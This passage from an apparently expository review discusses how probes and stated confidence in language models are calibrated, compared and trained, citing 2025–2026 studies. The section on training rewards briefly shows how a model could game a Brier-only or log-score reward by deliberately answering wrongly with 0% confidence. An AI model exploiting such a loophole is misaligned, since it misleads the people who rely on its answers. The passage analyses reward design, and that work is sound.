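The model, the sentences and the ranking are the same in every row, so the difference between 0.84 and 0.995 comes only from the penalty. Picking the penalty with the best log score on held-out cases fits the scale to how often the label is positive, as far as those cases allow, whereas picking it by accuracy or AUROC leaves the scale more or less arbitrary.

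The scale of some probes' outputs is set by convention. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used "mass-mean" probes, whose direction is the difference between the average activations of true and false claims. It divided each claim's position along that direction by the standard deviation of positions in the training set, then applied the logistic function. If true and false claims formed two equally large, very tight clusters, each cluster would lie one standard deviation from the midpoint. The probe would then output about 0.73 for true claims and 0.27 for false ones, even though it never made a mistake. A logistic probe trained without a regularization penalty would approach 1 and 0 on the same data. The convention caused no problem for most of the paper's analysis, which used only whether an output was above a threshold, but 0.73 would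 be a poor estimate of the chance that such a claim is true.

### Changing the base rate

A probe's output also includes the base rate of its training data. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that a case is true, given its activations, are the sum of two terms:

ln(share of true cases / share of false cases) + ln(frequency of these activations among true cases / frequency among false cases)

The first term comes from the mix of cases and the second from the activations. Researchers often train truth probes on equal numbers of true and false sentences, which makes the first term zero. To use the probe where the base rate is different, one subtracts the old first term and adds the new one:

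new log-odds = old log-odds − ln(r/(1 − r)) + ln(s/(1 − s))

where r is the share of true cases in the training data and s is the share where the probe is in use.

Suppose a probe trained on equal numbers of true and false cases outputs 0.99, but only one case in a thousand is true where it is used. The output is 4.6 in log-odds, and the new base rate is −6.9. Their sum is −2.3, or a probability of about 0.09. Counting cases gives the same answer. Because the training data was balanced, an output of 0.99 means that such activations are 99 times as common among true cases as among false ones. They might occur, for example, in 9.9% of true cases and 0.1% of false ones. Among a million new cases, 99 true ones and 999 false ones would then have these activations, so about 9% of the cases with them (99 of 1,098) would be true.

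The correction assumes that true cases have the same distribution of activations in both populations, and that false cases do too. This assumption often fails. If the false training sentences were obvious errors such as "Paris is in Japan", while those in use are plausible mistakes, high readings will be more common among false cases than they were in training, and even 0.09 will be too high. The correction also depends on the original 0.99 being accurate, and a few mislabeled training sentences can be enough to make a reading that extreme unreliable.

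Researchers sometimes set a probe's base rate by how they weight or select its training data, without meaning it as an estimate of how often the model is right. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer questions correctly, and gave right and wrong answers equal total weight. Such a probe behaves as if the model were right half the time. If the model is right on 80% of questions, a reading of 0.5 corresponds to an 80% chance of a correct answer. This doesn't affect their results, because they report only AUROC. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, selected questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of the data. If 65% of the answers in a probe's training data are right, but the model is right 90% of the time in ordinary use, a reading of 0.65 should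 be adjusted to 0.9.

### Probes on forecasts and mathematics

Sarfati and colleagues give the most detailed comparison of probe outputs with stated confidence. The main model they studied, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, answered correctly about 37% of the time, while its stated confidence averaged about 50%. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.2 to 1.6 made its repeated answers to a question agree less and less, but its accuracy and average stated confidence changed little.

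They took one forecast for each of about 52,000 training questions and had a language model judge whether the forecast was correct. They then trained probes to predict that judgment from the activations, holding back a tenth of the questions and keeping the version of each probe with the best log score on them. A forecast and its reasoning run to thousands of tokens, each with its own list of activations x_i, so the probes first had to combine N lists into one summary. The researchers compared three ways of doing this:

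| Method | Summary | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pooling | (1/N) Σ x_i | The average activation |
| Attention pooling | Σ a_i x_i, with a_i = e^(q·x_i) / Σ_j e^(q·x_j) | An average weighted towards certain tokens, which the fitted vector q picks out |
| Covariance pooling | (1/N) Σ (x_i L)ᵀ(x_i R) | Which features tend to occur together |

In covariance pooling, the fitted matrices L and R each reduce an activation list to 64 numbers. The summary contains the average of each product of a number from one set and a number from the other. All three methods convert their summary into a probability with a weighted sum and a logistic function. Only the mean-pooled version is linear in the activations themselves.

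The researchers trained probes of each type at all 36 layers and at seven points in the reasoning. Probes at layers 19 to 24 ranked forecasts best. Probes that read only the prompt had an AUROC of about 0.76, so most of the information about whether a forecast would be right was present before the model wrote any reasoning. Attention probes ranked forecasts well but were persistently overconfident. Covariance probes ranked them about as well and were much better calibrated. Greater flexibility alone can't explain the attention probes' overconfidence, because the covariance probes have far more fitted weights.

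The final choice was a covariance probe at layer 21. As described earlier, on 3,020 forecasts for 302 test questions, it had about the same AUROC as stated confidence and less than half the calibration error (0.044 against 0.093). The comparison of layers and methods used the same test questions, so these results may slightly overstate the probe's performance. The probe also had lower calibration error than stated confidence on questions from other sources, with 0.064 against 0.089 on sports news and 0.140 against 0.178 on Al Jazeera.

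Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the model's overconfidence comes more from how it reports its confidence than from a lack of self-knowledge. The nearly equal AUROCs suggest a more modest interpretation, that the probe's advantage was almost entirely in the scale of its outputs, which it learned from tens of thousands of graded forecasts. Recalibrating the stated figures on the same forecasts could probably have closed much of the gap.

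The evidence that activations add information is stronger for two open models from Zhipu AI, neither of which had extra training in forecasting for this experiment. Their probes were trained on 11,835 forecasts and tested on 2,960.

| Model | Probe | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated | ECE, probe | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Mean pooling, layer 28 | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
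| GLM-4.5-Air | Attention pooling, layer 18 | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

Part of the improvement in ranking may have come from the probe's access to reasoning in which the model had already drafted its answer or probability. After the researchers removed such cases, the probe's lead in AUROC was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air (95% interval 0.069 to 0.149) and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, where the interval included zero.

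The mathematics test gave a mixed result. The researchers trained probes on 3,999 problems from a standard collection and tested them on 580 attempts at harder competition problems. The probes read activations just before the final answer in two models, Qwen3-8B without further training and a copy trained with DCPO, which rewards correct reasoning and accurate stated confidence separately.

| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, best alternative | ECE, probe | ECE, best alternative |
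|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.894 | 0.752 | 0.083 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3-8B with DCPO | 0.929 | 0.865 | 0.143 | 0.125 |

Token probabilities were the best alternative to the probe for ranking in both models. For calibration in the second model, the best alternative was recalibrated stated confidence, which did slightly better than the probe. So a probe's calibration advantage can disappear once stated confidence is recalibrated too, especially if training has already improved the stated figures.

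Kale compared linear probes with stated confidence in five open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. The best probe had a lower calibration error than confidence stated after the answer, by 0.17 on factual questions, 0.18 on logic and 0.06 on mathematics. Its AUROC was higher by 0.10, 0.15 and 0.07. The AUROC figures are better evidence because calibration error depends on the base rate. Kale trained and tested the probes at the same artificial base rate, which helped their calibration, while the models had no information about that rate when they stated their confidence.

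### Standards for calling a representation a belief

A well-calibrated probe shows that a model's activations contain information about truth, but it doesn't establish that this information amounts to a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for a representation to count as a belief, each of which can be met by degrees.

Accuracy requires the readings to be mostly right on questions where one would expect the model to have true beliefs. If the model has credences, a strictly proper scoring rule measures their accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. But researchers can test accuracy only on settled questions, where many other properties coincide with truth, such as being widely believed or easy to verify online. For example, in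 earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested truth probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained on sentences without negations. On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the set included sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

Readings are coherent if they obey the rules of probability, extend to combinations of sentences and stay the same under rewording. For example, swapping the halves of "Paris is in France and Proust was French" should not change its reading. Matta and colleagues use a constant reading to show that calibration does not ensure coherence. The forecaster who always said 0.7 was perfectly calibrated, but would also give 0.7 to each of three answers that exclude one another, and those probabilities add up to more than 1. Coherence isn't enough either, because a probe could be tracking whether most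 Westerners believe a sentence, which behaves much like truth when sentences are negated or combined.

Uniformity means that the same method of reading should work across subjects. A probe for truth is most useful on questions whose answers nobody knows. Those questions can't be in its training data, so the probe has to generalize from others. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some weak evidence against uniformity from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found that the direction separating true from false differed between affirmative and negated statements about cities. Generalizing to a new text format may be easier. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applied a probe trained on plain sentences to statements in a chat format. The AUROC was 0.92 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.99 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. However, AUROC doesn't measure whether a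 reading of 0.9 meant the same in both formats. According to the paper, its probes may also track how likely or coherent a statement is, rather than whether the model believes it.

Use requires the model to rely on the representation when it decides what to write. Suppose a user is going out in the rain and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A researcher could shift the activations that represent "umbrellas keep people dry" toward falsehood. If the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it uses the representation. Probing alone can't provide such evidence. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) discusses a probe that detects when a model has been reasoning from corrupted input, and notes that detecting this state doesn't guarantee that one can predict the model's behavior.

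### Testing probe outputs for coherence

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested calibrated probe outputs for coherence in 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They sorted statements into true, false and neither. The "neither" statements were about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", on which a model should suspend belief. Their probes' raw scores were not probabilities, so they used separate statements to fit a function that converts the scores to probabilities.

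They then trained a second probe on conditional sentences of the form "Given x, P". In the logic they adopted, such a sentence is true only if P is true and x is not false. If the first probe gives P a probability of 0.95, the second should give "Given x, P" at most 0.95. This differs from ordinary conditional probability, which can be higher than the probability of P alone. This rule and three similar inequalities define coherence for a pair of statements.

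For every model and subject, at most 0.21% of pairs satisfied all four inequalities, but most violations were small. The researchers calculated the root-mean-square change needed to make each pair's nine probabilities coherent. The median change was 0.015 for the locations of cities, 0.052 for the uses of medicines and 0.062 for the definitions of words. The researchers describe the readings as approximately coherent.

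That description is fair for probabilities near 0.5, but less so for those near 0 or 1. Raising a probability by 0.015 changes its log-odds by 0.06 if it starts at 0.5, but by 1.4 if it starts at 0.98. Mass-mean probes also departed further from coherence than the main probes did.

Coherence may also come from how the probes were trained. The labels for the conditional sentences followed from the labels for their parts, so two probes that recovered their labels perfectly would be coherent whatever the model believed. Gorbett and colleagues provide evidence that training can build in consistency. They gave pairs of models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", and looked at cases where the probes of both models accepted the false claim. When the probes had been trained on both claims in each pair, both probes also accepted the true claim, contradicting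 themselves, in 5% to 39% of these cases across three datasets, compared with 20% to 98% when they had been trained on only one claim from each pair. A probe trained for consistency often accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, an error that no coherence test can detect.

Matta and colleagues suggest distinguishing incoherent credences from faulty measurement by checking whether the readings also change when statements are reworded, which would suggest that the measurement is at fault. When Dies and colleagues trained a probe on pairs of statements joined by "and", it gave different estimates for "x and P" and "P and x". Some of the incoherence in their readings may therefore come from the probes' sensitivity to wording.

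Dies and colleagues also compared the readings with behavior. For each statement a model appeared to believe, they took other statements that the model did not disbelieve, placed each after "Given", and computed the share that left the original statement's reading above a threshold. They then paired statements with similar readings but different shares and challenged the model's answers three times in conversation. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's support moved more, on average, for the statement with the lower share, but the uncertainty interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11. The result links the probes to later behavior, but it doesn't show that the model relies on what they read. The researchers say that calibrating a probe does not establish that its output is the model's credence.

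### Reading a credence or making a new prediction

A probe trained to predict whether a model's answers are correct could work in two ways. The activations might contain the model's own estimate of whether its answer is right, which the probe reads. Or the probe might use other information in the activations, such as the question's topic and difficulty, to make a prediction the model never made. The probe's outputs would be calibrated either way.

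To separate these possibilities, Ashuach and colleagues trained one set of probes to predict a model's correctness from its own activations and another set to predict it from a different model's activations on the same question. The second model can represent how hard a question is, but it has no access to the first model's internal state. The main experiments used three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and five sets of questions, and the probes read activations from before the model answered. On the full test sets, a model's own activations generally gave little or no advantage over the other model's.

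However, the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so a probe that predicted the second model's success would usually predict the first's as well. The researchers therefore looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, probes on a model's own activations now did better in all nine comparisons, and their advantage grew in later layers. The advantage was still small, and in a version that added a 32-billion-parameter model, the average lead in AUROC across layers never exceeded 0.034. There was no advantage on mathematics questions.

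These results suggest that probes on factual questions detect some private information, perhaps whether the model has recalled the fact, but that most of the information they detect is also available to other models. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reached a more negative conclusion with larger models. Qwen2.5-72B predicted whether Llama3-70B's answers were correct better than Llama3-70B did, apparently because it could answer more of the questions correctly. Even when the predictor was given only the question, neither model predicted its own correctness better than the other model did.

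Probes that read only a question, as in *No Answer Needed* (2025), may succeed because the model represents early on whether it can answer, or because the probe recognizes the kinds of questions that models get wrong. Ashuach and colleagues found that names and nouns alone accounted for much of the probes' success on factual questions, which supports the second explanation. So does a later comparison in which a text-only baseline matched probes. By contrast, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) tried to predict a model's behavior and correctness from 202 surface features (word statistics and the lengths of the question and answer). The AUROC was only 0.56 to 0.59, so the paper's probes must have used more than these features. But this is a weak test of whether the probes read information private to the model, because a capable reader of the text could also learn far more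 than word counts show.

Sarfati and colleagues added news articles to forecasting prompts or removed them, and recorded how the model's stated probability and the probe's output changed. In 1,792 cases, the two moved in the same direction 84% of the time, and the sizes of the changes had a rank correlation of 0.57. In 107 cases, removing an article changed the forecast but not the written reasoning, and the two still moved in the same direction 79% of the time. The probe is clearly sensitive to something that also affects what the model states. But removing a useful article lowers both a forecaster's confidence and its chance of being right, so we can't tell from this experiment which of the two the probe's output tracked.

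The difference matters most when a model is confidently wrong, as in the earlier example of a misconception held with a credence of 0.95. If the activations also show that the question is of a kind the model usually gets wrong, a probe trained on correctness should give a low output, perhaps 0.2. That number is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust the answer, but as a reading of the model's credence it is off by 4.3 units of log-odds. More training data would make this error more consistent, because the probe would get better at predicting correctness.

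## What does a stated confidence measure?

A stated confidence is generated text, so the "90%" in the Danube example can depend on how the model evaluates its answer, which numbers people tend to write, how the request is worded and how developers trained the model. Experiments on open models suggest that the number does reflect the model's evaluation of its answer, but most models use only a few round values, usually high ones.

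### Round numbers near the top of the scale

Research on stated confidence began in 2022, when Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence. According to Kim and Kang, Katherine Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that stated figures were better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) reports that in 2024 Miao Xiong and colleagues found that most stated figures were multiples of five between 80% and 100%.

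Newer models do much the same. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, gave six models 3,136 questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. The models had to rate their confidence in each answer with a whole number from 0 ("no confidence") to 100 ("absolute certainty").

| Model | Most common number | Share of answers with it | Share with the top three numbers | Different numbers used |
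|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 92% | 17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 78% | 28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 82% | 24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 89% | 19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 90% | 15 |

Between 89% and 97% of the stated confidences were multiples of five. The numbers the models wrote most often were too high. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 79% of the questions where it wrote 100, and GPT-5.2 on 85% of those where it wrote 95. The numbers still ranked answers fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.88, because a model that writes 95 for most answers can write 80 for the doubtful ones.

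Rounding a stated confidence to the nearest five loses little information in the middle of the scale and a lot near the ends. A model that rounds this way writes 50 for anything between 47.5% and 52.5%, a range of 0.2 units of log-odds. It writes 95 for anything between 92.5% and 97.5%, a range of 1.2 units, and 100 for anything higher, so it reports the same number for a 1 in 50 risk of error as for a 1 in a million risk.

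Stated confidence also depends on the scale that the prompt offers. Dai and Wang measured how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. A score of 1 means that the stated confidence uses all the information available from the task itself. All seven models in this comparison scored higher with a scale from 0 to 20 than with one from 0 to 100. GPT-5.2 scored 0.95 instead of 0.92, for example, and Qwen3-30B scored 0.68 instead of 0.62. All six main models scored worse with a scale from 60 to 100, where 60 meant no confidence, because their answers stayed near the top instead of spreading over the new range. On a scale from 3 to 38, multiples of five made up 58% to 68% of the answers, although only 7 of the 36 whole numbers are multiples of five. Up to 21% of a model's answers on that scale were clearly out of range. A model that started from a definite probability and converted it to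 the requested scale would not behave like this.

Asking a model for several estimates and averaging them gives less extreme probabilities than asking for one. Jhang showed models a description of a scene and asked how likely a further statement about it was to be true, requesting either one probability or five estimates with weights. In all 15 setups, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, averaging the five estimates reduced the share of extreme answers (5% or lower, or 95% or higher) by 7 to 39 percentage points. The statements had no known probabilities, so we can't tell which answers were closer to the truth. Models may also be less overconfident when they answer in words than when they give numbers. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly claimed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it answered in words and in 80% when it answered with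 a number.

Models still usually state high confidence. *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026) found that the median model of 33 stated 90 or more on 91% of questions. Setting aside answers with a stated confidence below 50 would therefore exclude almost none, whereas a threshold between 90 and 95 worked for most of the models. But some of the strongest models of late 2026 state confidence quite differently. In *EarthRecord* (2026), 12 models used tools to answer questions about changes in land and water from four decades of satellite data, and gave a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer. Some questions needed only a calculation from recorded variables, and others needed a map.

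| Model | Answers stated at 0.9 or above | Share of those that were right | Calculation: average stated / accuracy | Map: average stated / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9% | 100% | 0.71 / 0.94 | 0.63 / 0.79 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.7% | 100% | 0.62 / 0.85 | 0.45 / 0.60 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 54.6% | 98% | 0.90 / 0.95 | 0.84 / 0.89 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.1% | 85% | 0.94 / 0.92 | 0.91 / 0.66 |

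The two Claude models were underconfident on both kinds of question. When Opus 5.5 stated less than 0.7, it was right 79% of the time, nearly as often as Gemini 3 Flash was when it stated 0.9 or more. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a similar contrast on a quiz about reading charts. Anthropic's Fable 5 stated an average confidence of 89% and was right on 97% of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stated an average of 98% and was right on 84%. Readers can no longer safely assume that a stated confidence is too high without knowing which model it came from.

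### Recovering finer gradations

Token probabilities can undo some of the rounding, for models that make them available. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that Qwen3-32B used only eight different numbers when it judged film reviews, and wrote exactly 95% for more than half of them. Their remedy replaces each printed digit with its expected value:

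confidence = 10 × Σ d × p_1(d) + Σ d × p_2(d)

Here p_1(d) and p_2(d) are the probabilities that the first and second digits are d. Suppose the first digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, and the second is 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. The model will most likely print 95, but the formula gives 87 + 4 = 91. For another answer that the model also prints as 95, the first digit might be 9 with probability 0.95 and 8 with probability 0.05. With the same probabilities for the second digit, the formula would then give 93.5. The formula ignores the fact that the second digit's probabilities depend on the first digit.

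In tests by Merdjanovska and colleagues, the formula produced at least 630 different values, while the printed numbers took at most 12. The main benefit is a wider choice of thresholds for discarding low-confidence answers. In one test, a user had to discard 28% of answers to reach 98% accuracy, instead of 40% with the printed numbers. AUROC rose by only 0.9 percentage points, so the finer values contained little new information about which answers were right. The method also can't correct overconfidence, because it gives roughly the average of the numbers the model would write if asked many times.

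### Words for probability

A phrase such as "unlikely" is useful only if the model and the reader attach similar probabilities to it. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of 11 phrases, ten times each. They compared the results with human averages that an earlier review had compiled from 20 studies.

On average, the models ranked the phrases in the same order as people did and gave nearly the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the other phrases, the models tended to give higher numbers than people did. "Possible" averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people, although people disagree about this word, and some place it near 0 and others near 50. The models' numbers for opposites also came closer to adding up to 100. Their numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" added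 up to 96, compared with 85 for people.

The gap between models and people may be about two points larger for negative words such as "unlikely" and "improbable" than for positive ones, but the evidence for that difference is borderline. A patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" could therefore infer a somewhat lower probability than the model associates with the word.

This assumes that a model chooses words by the same scale it uses to interpret them. To check, Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a matching phrase, and then asked in a separate query what number the phrase meant. On average, GPT-5.5 answered within 4.5 points of the original number and Claude Opus 4.5 within 6.6. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B missed by 27 and 28 points, worse than the average error of 25 from always answering 50, so a reader can learn almost nothing from the phrases such small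 models choose.

Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work by Belem and colleagues, in which models gave the same uncertainty phrase a higher number when it came with a statement they believed. People do this too, but much less. A model that interprets another model's "probably" may therefore report a mixture of the other model's confidence and its own.

### How a model produces the number

A model might work out its confidence only when a user asks for it, or it might do so while it answers and store the result. Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, mainly on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which has 62 layers. Their prompt contained a trivia question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, a request to choose one of ten confidence phrases, and finally the word "Confidence" followed by a colon. Each token's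 activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so activations at the line break can't be a response to the request, which comes later.

The researchers calculated the average difference between activations in high-confidence and low-confidence cases, then added it to the activations at one position, a technique known as steering. At the line break, adding the difference raised the stated confidence and subtracting it lowered the confidence, with the largest effects at layers 21 to 25. Steering also worked at the final colon, but the effect peaked later, at layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token right after the line break.

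Next, they overwrote the activations of the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, to remove the information about what the answer was. The model's stated confidence fell to the lowest phrase. They then restored the original activations at a single position and layer, a method called patching. Restoring the line break at about layer 25 brought back part of the lost confidence, and restoring the final colon after layer 30 brought back nearly all of it. Consistent with this, replacing only the line break's activations with an average changed the stated confidence in some cases.

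One experiment swapped the line break's activations between questions to test whether the line break merely stores the answer for later layers to judge. Giving a high-confidence question the activations from a low-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, and the reverse swap raised it. Both shifts were larger than those from swaps between questions of equal confidence. The increase is more convincing than the decrease, because inserting the answer to a different question should only have made the model less confident.

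They also blocked attention, the mechanism by which one position reads another. With a short prompt that asked for a single digit, blocking attention from the final colon to the line break changed the stated digit in about 21% of cases. Blocking attention from the colon to the question and the answer had no more effect than a control. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer, at earlier layers, changed about 20% of digits. The information therefore seems to flow from the answer to the line break and then to the final colon. In the longer prompt with ten phrases, blocking the path from the line break to the colon had no effect, possibly because the information passed through the hundred or more tokens in between.

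The stored evaluation is more than a summary of token probabilities. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Steering and patching at the position just before the answer, where the model produces the answer's first token, did not change the stated confidence.

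However, the extra information did not make the stated confidence a better guide to whether the answer was right. Its AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average token log-probability. Some of that 38% may therefore have little to do with correctness. Kumaran and colleagues found the same pattern in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The pattern largely held in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons before answering, although disrupting the line break alone had little effect there. All three models are far smaller than the strongest models of late 2026.

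### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

If models evaluate their answers, it is puzzling that the confidence they state is so often badly calibrated. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for a reason in the activations of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one linear probe on activations from a prompt that asked only for a solution, to predict how often the model would solve the problem in 50 attempts. They trained a second probe to predict the confidence the model stated when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem.

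On new questions, the probes for one Qwen model explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% in stated confidence. But the two probes' weight vectors were nearly perpendicular. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Moving the activations along one probe's direction would therefore hardly change the other probe's output.

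The result shows that a model could change the confidence it states without changing the activations that predict its success. Stated confidence and accuracy could still be related. Activations can vary together along two perpendicular directions, as height and weight do on a chart with perpendicular axes, so the outputs of the two probes could be correlated.

The relation between accuracy and confidence also depended on the prompt. Miao and Ungar computed a confidence direction by subtracting the average activations of low-confidence cases from those of high-confidence cases, and computed an accuracy direction in the same way. The similarity between the two directions reached +0.26 when the model only rated its chances. It fell as low as −0.63 when the model had to rate its chances and solve the problem in one reply, which means the activations typical of high confidence resembled those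 typical of failure.

Miao and Ungar call this the reasoning contamination effect and suggest that the model mistakes effort for engagement. The name doesn't quite fit, because their combined prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The instruction to solve the problem seems enough to cause the reversal. Kumaran and colleagues studied a third situation, in which the model rated an answer already in its context, so the reversal may not apply to their prompts.

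The researchers then used the accuracy probe to correct the stated number, in three steps:

1. The probe estimates the model's chance of solving a problem, and a conversion map fitted on other problems calibrates the estimate.
2. A second fitted curve gives the amount of steering that produces, on average, a stated confidence equal to that estimate.
3. The model rates its chances 50 times under that amount of steering, and the average is the final reading.

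On competition mathematics, this reduced the expected calibration error of stated confidence from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. Miao and Ungar conclude that models know how likely they are to be right but don't report it accurately. The experiment shows that stated confidence can be made to follow the probe. It is weaker evidence that the models knew how likely they were to be right, because the probe was trained on graded attempts and may be making a prediction that the models never made. The comparison also leaves out the calibrated probe, which would give a similar number without 50 extra replies.

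### How training changes the number

Post-training tends to raise stated confidence. In Miao and Ungar's tests, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B stated an average confidence of less than 55%, and the version trained to follow instructions stated 88%. This is partly because a reward for correct answers doesn't depend on the stated confidence. Suppose an answer has a chance c of being right, and the model earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected reward is c, whether the model states 60% or 99%. Other influences then determine the stated confidence, and it goes up if the people who rate replies prefer ones that sound sure.

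Adding a Brier penalty gives the model a reason to state its doubts. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward becomes

R = y − (q − y)²

The expected Brier penalty, as shown earlier, is (q − c)² + c(1 − c). Subtracting it from the expected correctness reward, c, gives

E[R] = c² − (q − c)²

The second term is zero when q = c and negative otherwise, so the model scores best on average by stating its true chance of success. If c is 0.6, stating 60% scores 0.36 on average, while stating 95% scores 0.24. The first term, c², grows with c, so the model still scores higher by finding the answer most likely to be right.

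The correctness reward is still necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, the expected reward at q = c is −c(1 − c), which is highest when c is 0 or 1. A model could then get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0%. Replacing the Brier penalty with the log score brings this problem back for hard questions, even with the correctness reward in place. If the best available answer has a 10% chance of being right, giving it with a confidence of 10% earns 0.10 − 0.33 = −0.23 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0% earns 0.

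The Brier penalty is weak near certainty. Stating 100% when the true chance is 60% lowers expected reward by 0.16, but stating 100% when the true chance is 99% lowers it by only 0.0001. Training with this penalty can therefore correct gross overconfidence but do little to calibrate stated confidences above 95%. It also pushes stated confidence toward the model's success rate on questions it can't tell apart. Like the output of a conversion map fitted to outcomes, that rate may differ from the model's credence.

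RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards) uses this combination of correctness and Brier penalty. DCPO instead keeps the two rewards separate. In the mathematics test by Sarfati and colleagues, the lowest calibration error without a probe for Qwen3-8B trained with DCPO was less than half that of the ordinary model.

Better calibration does not make stated confidence more fine-grained, though. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) weighted training attempts by the stated confidence of RLCR and DCPO models. The stated confidence took only a handful of values within each group of attempts, and weighting by it did not improve accuracy the way weighting by a continuous measure of confidence had.

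*ConfTuner* (2025) trains the probabilities of the numbers directly. After an answer, it takes the probability w_i that the model gives to each whole number i from 0 to 100 and applies a Brier-style penalty to the whole set. If the penalty for each number is its squared distance from the outcome, the expected total is

Σ w_i × (i/100 − c)² + c(1 − c)

This is lowest when all the probability is on the whole number nearest to 100c, so the model learns to write the right percentage. But if training fully succeeded, the digit probabilities would contain no further detail for a method like that of Merdjanovska and colleagues to recover.

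Such training can also fail because of its examples. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to teach a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to state how consistently it answers a question. Before training, the model stated nearly maximum confidence on 98% of trivia questions, and its AUROC was 0.554, barely better than chance. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 other questions and set the target confidence by how many were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The target therefore measured accuracy and not just consistency, since ten identical wrong answers would give a target of 5%.

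Cacioli's preregistered plan included a rule to train only on questions where the model's most common answer was correct. The rule was meant to avoid training the model on false answers, but it removed nearly every example with a low target confidence, and the model learned to output 95% confidence almost every time. Its AUROC fell to 0.509, and its accuracy dropped from 57% to 50%.

Dropping the rule raised the AUROC to 0.774, while a control model trained on shuffled targets scored 0.501. The new model almost always gave a confidence of either 95% or 5%. It was right on 77% of the questions where it gave 95% and on 22% of those where it gave 5%. It used mostly these two values because 85% of the training targets were at one extreme or the other, as the model had usually got all ten samples right or all ten wrong. Its accuracy was again about 50%, so the training had changed its answers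 as well as its confidence. Cacioli tried this version only after the planned one had failed, so the improvement needs replication.

### Training the number on a probe

Probes often predict success better than stated confidence does, so training a model to state a probe's output would give users who see only text a more useful number. Someone who can already run the probe would gain nothing and would lose stated confidence as a separate check.

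Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false before any reading. A probe and a stated confidence each give it 0.9, both readings are calibrated, and their errors are independent. Each reading multiplies the odds by 9, so the combined odds are 81 to 1, or a probability of 0.988. If the stated confidence only repeats the probe's reading, the probability stays at 0.9. Someone who still treated the two as independent would expect to be wrong about one in 82 such claims but would be wrong about one in ten.

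Calibration scores would not reveal the loss, because the stated number would probably become better calibrated as it came to match the probe. The two readings are unlikely to be fully independent even without such training, since the evaluation that Kumaran and colleagues found at the line break influences the stated number and a probe can also read it. But training on the probe's output also teaches the model the probe's particular mistakes. If the probe gives high readings whenever a question mentions a famous person, the model will learn to state high confidence on those questions too, and comparing the two readings will not expose the error.

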